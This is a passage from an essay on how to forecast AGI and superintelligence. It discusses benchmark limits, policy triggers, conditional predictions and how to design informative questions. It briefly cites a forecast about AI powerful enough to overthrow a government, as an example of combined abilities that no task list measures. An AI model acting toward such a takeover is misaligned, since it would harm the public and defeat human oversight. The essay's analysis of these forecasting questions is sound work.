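Neither score would have settled whether Astra was AGI. ARC Prize warns against treating a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 as proof of AGI, and Astra scored only 41.4 percent on AutomationBench, another test in OpenAI's results. The AGI Society also warned against confusing one system with another. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra was only used to help check it. A forecasting question about "an AI system" has to specify whether unreleased models count and how anyone outside the company would learn of them.

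### Forecasting something else

Some researchers would rather stop forecasting AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, that AI's effects on the world do not change suddenly at any threshold of capability. Businesses take years to reorganize around a new technology, so an announcement that AGI had arrived would give an employer or a government very little to act on. If they are right, people should forecast adoption, productivity and accidents instead.

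That is persuasive for an AI about as good as an office worker, but less so for superintelligence, because an AI that greatly speeds up its own development could matter a great deal before any outside business adopts it. Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about whether such a speed-up will happen. A forecaster who drops the target because nothing sudden will follow from it is taking a side in that dispute.

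Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues would replace the concept of AGI with that of a system that can adapt to any human task, but forecasting such a system would require most of the same choices about tasks and how to weight them.

Sarma and colleagues advise government planners not to wait for an agreed probability, though they don't tell them to ignore forecasts. Defense planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first settling how likely it is, because such a war is plausible, would be very serious and takes a long time to prepare for. Governments could likewise plan for several scenarios involving very capable AI and set triggers for revising those plans. One suggested trigger is AI that can complete multi-week software projects without help. Sarma and colleagues also recommend basing each policy on the evidence relevant to it, so that safety rules respond to what AI can do and job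 programs respond to what is happening in the labor market.

This is good advice for an official whose decisions don't depend on the word "superintelligence", but it doesn't remove the problems of forecasting. An agency can't plan for every imaginable scenario, so someone has to decide which ones are probable enough to fund. A trigger also needs resolution criteria, such as whether one successful project counts or the AI must succeed nine times out of ten. Vagueness does less damage here than in a bet, because officials can revise a trigger, and a false alarm leads only to an unnecessary review. A late alarm could be much worse. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if AGI arrives within one to four years, events may overtake much of the preparation they describe.

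They also want forecasters to make more conditional predictions, such as how AI will progress if a government adopts a certain policy. These are easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, gives the example of an election. If Democrats are more likely to win when the economy is already bad, then a Democratic victory predicts a bad economy even if it does nothing to cause one. Similarly, governments are most likely to pause AI development if systems have become alarmingly capable, so the probability of superintelligence by 2035 might be higher given a pause in 2028 than without one, even if the pause delays it by years. An official who took that figure as the effect of a pause would wrongly conclude that pausing makes superintelligence by 2035 more likely.

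### What a list leaves out

The best reason to keep general superintelligence as a target is that a list of separate abilities may miss what a broadly superior system could do. A list might include separate tests of programming, persuasion, planning and military strategy. Paul Christiano's forecast was about AI powerful enough to overthrow the government, which might require all four abilities at once and the judgment to know when to use each. High scores would be a warning, but none of the tests would measure the combination. People also write lists from what they can already imagine. A committee in 1960 listing the important uses of computers would probably have included payroll and missile guidance but left out search engines.

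Developers can also train for a fixed list of tasks. Metaculus proposed a yearly contest that would change its tasks every year without telling developers beforehand, and would rank systems by how general they are instead of simply passing or failing them. One commenter worried that a well-publicized contest would encourage companies to build more capable systems faster. That is a real drawback, although companies already had plenty of encouragement by late 2026.

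Keeping the broad target in mind also helps a forecaster to choose small questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives a probability of 0.4 to AI that beats top experts at 95 percent of cognitive tasks by 2035. She is considering two questions that will resolve by the end of 2028:

- Will AI complete ten randomly chosen software projects, each of which would take a person several weeks? She gives this 0.6. A yes would raise her 0.4 to 0.55, and a no would lower it to 0.175.
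- Will a robot assemble the model Ferrari? She gives this 0.5. A yes would raise her 0.4 only to 0.42, and a no would lower it only to 0.38.

Both questions can be equally exact, but the software question is far more useful to her. She can see this only if she keeps the broad target in mind. A dozen questions as informative as the software question would make a good cluster of the kind Tetlock proposed, and she would learn something from them long before 2035.

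For the broad target, the forecaster could combine a list with a judge. The question might specify that in 2035 a named organization will draw 100 tasks at random from a published catalog of human work and add 20 that a panel considers important and the catalog lacks. It would then compare AI with top experts on these tasks under a stated harness, budget and pass mark. Nobody knows today which tasks those will be, so developers couldn't train for them specifically. The clairvoyant could still answer, because the draw, the panel's choices and the scores are all future facts. The forecaster would have to predict some human decisions along with the technology, but far fewer than if she had to predict when Bostrom or Huang will use a word. The Loebner Prize closed before anyone won its silver medal, so she should also write down who will run the comparison if the organization closes before 2035.
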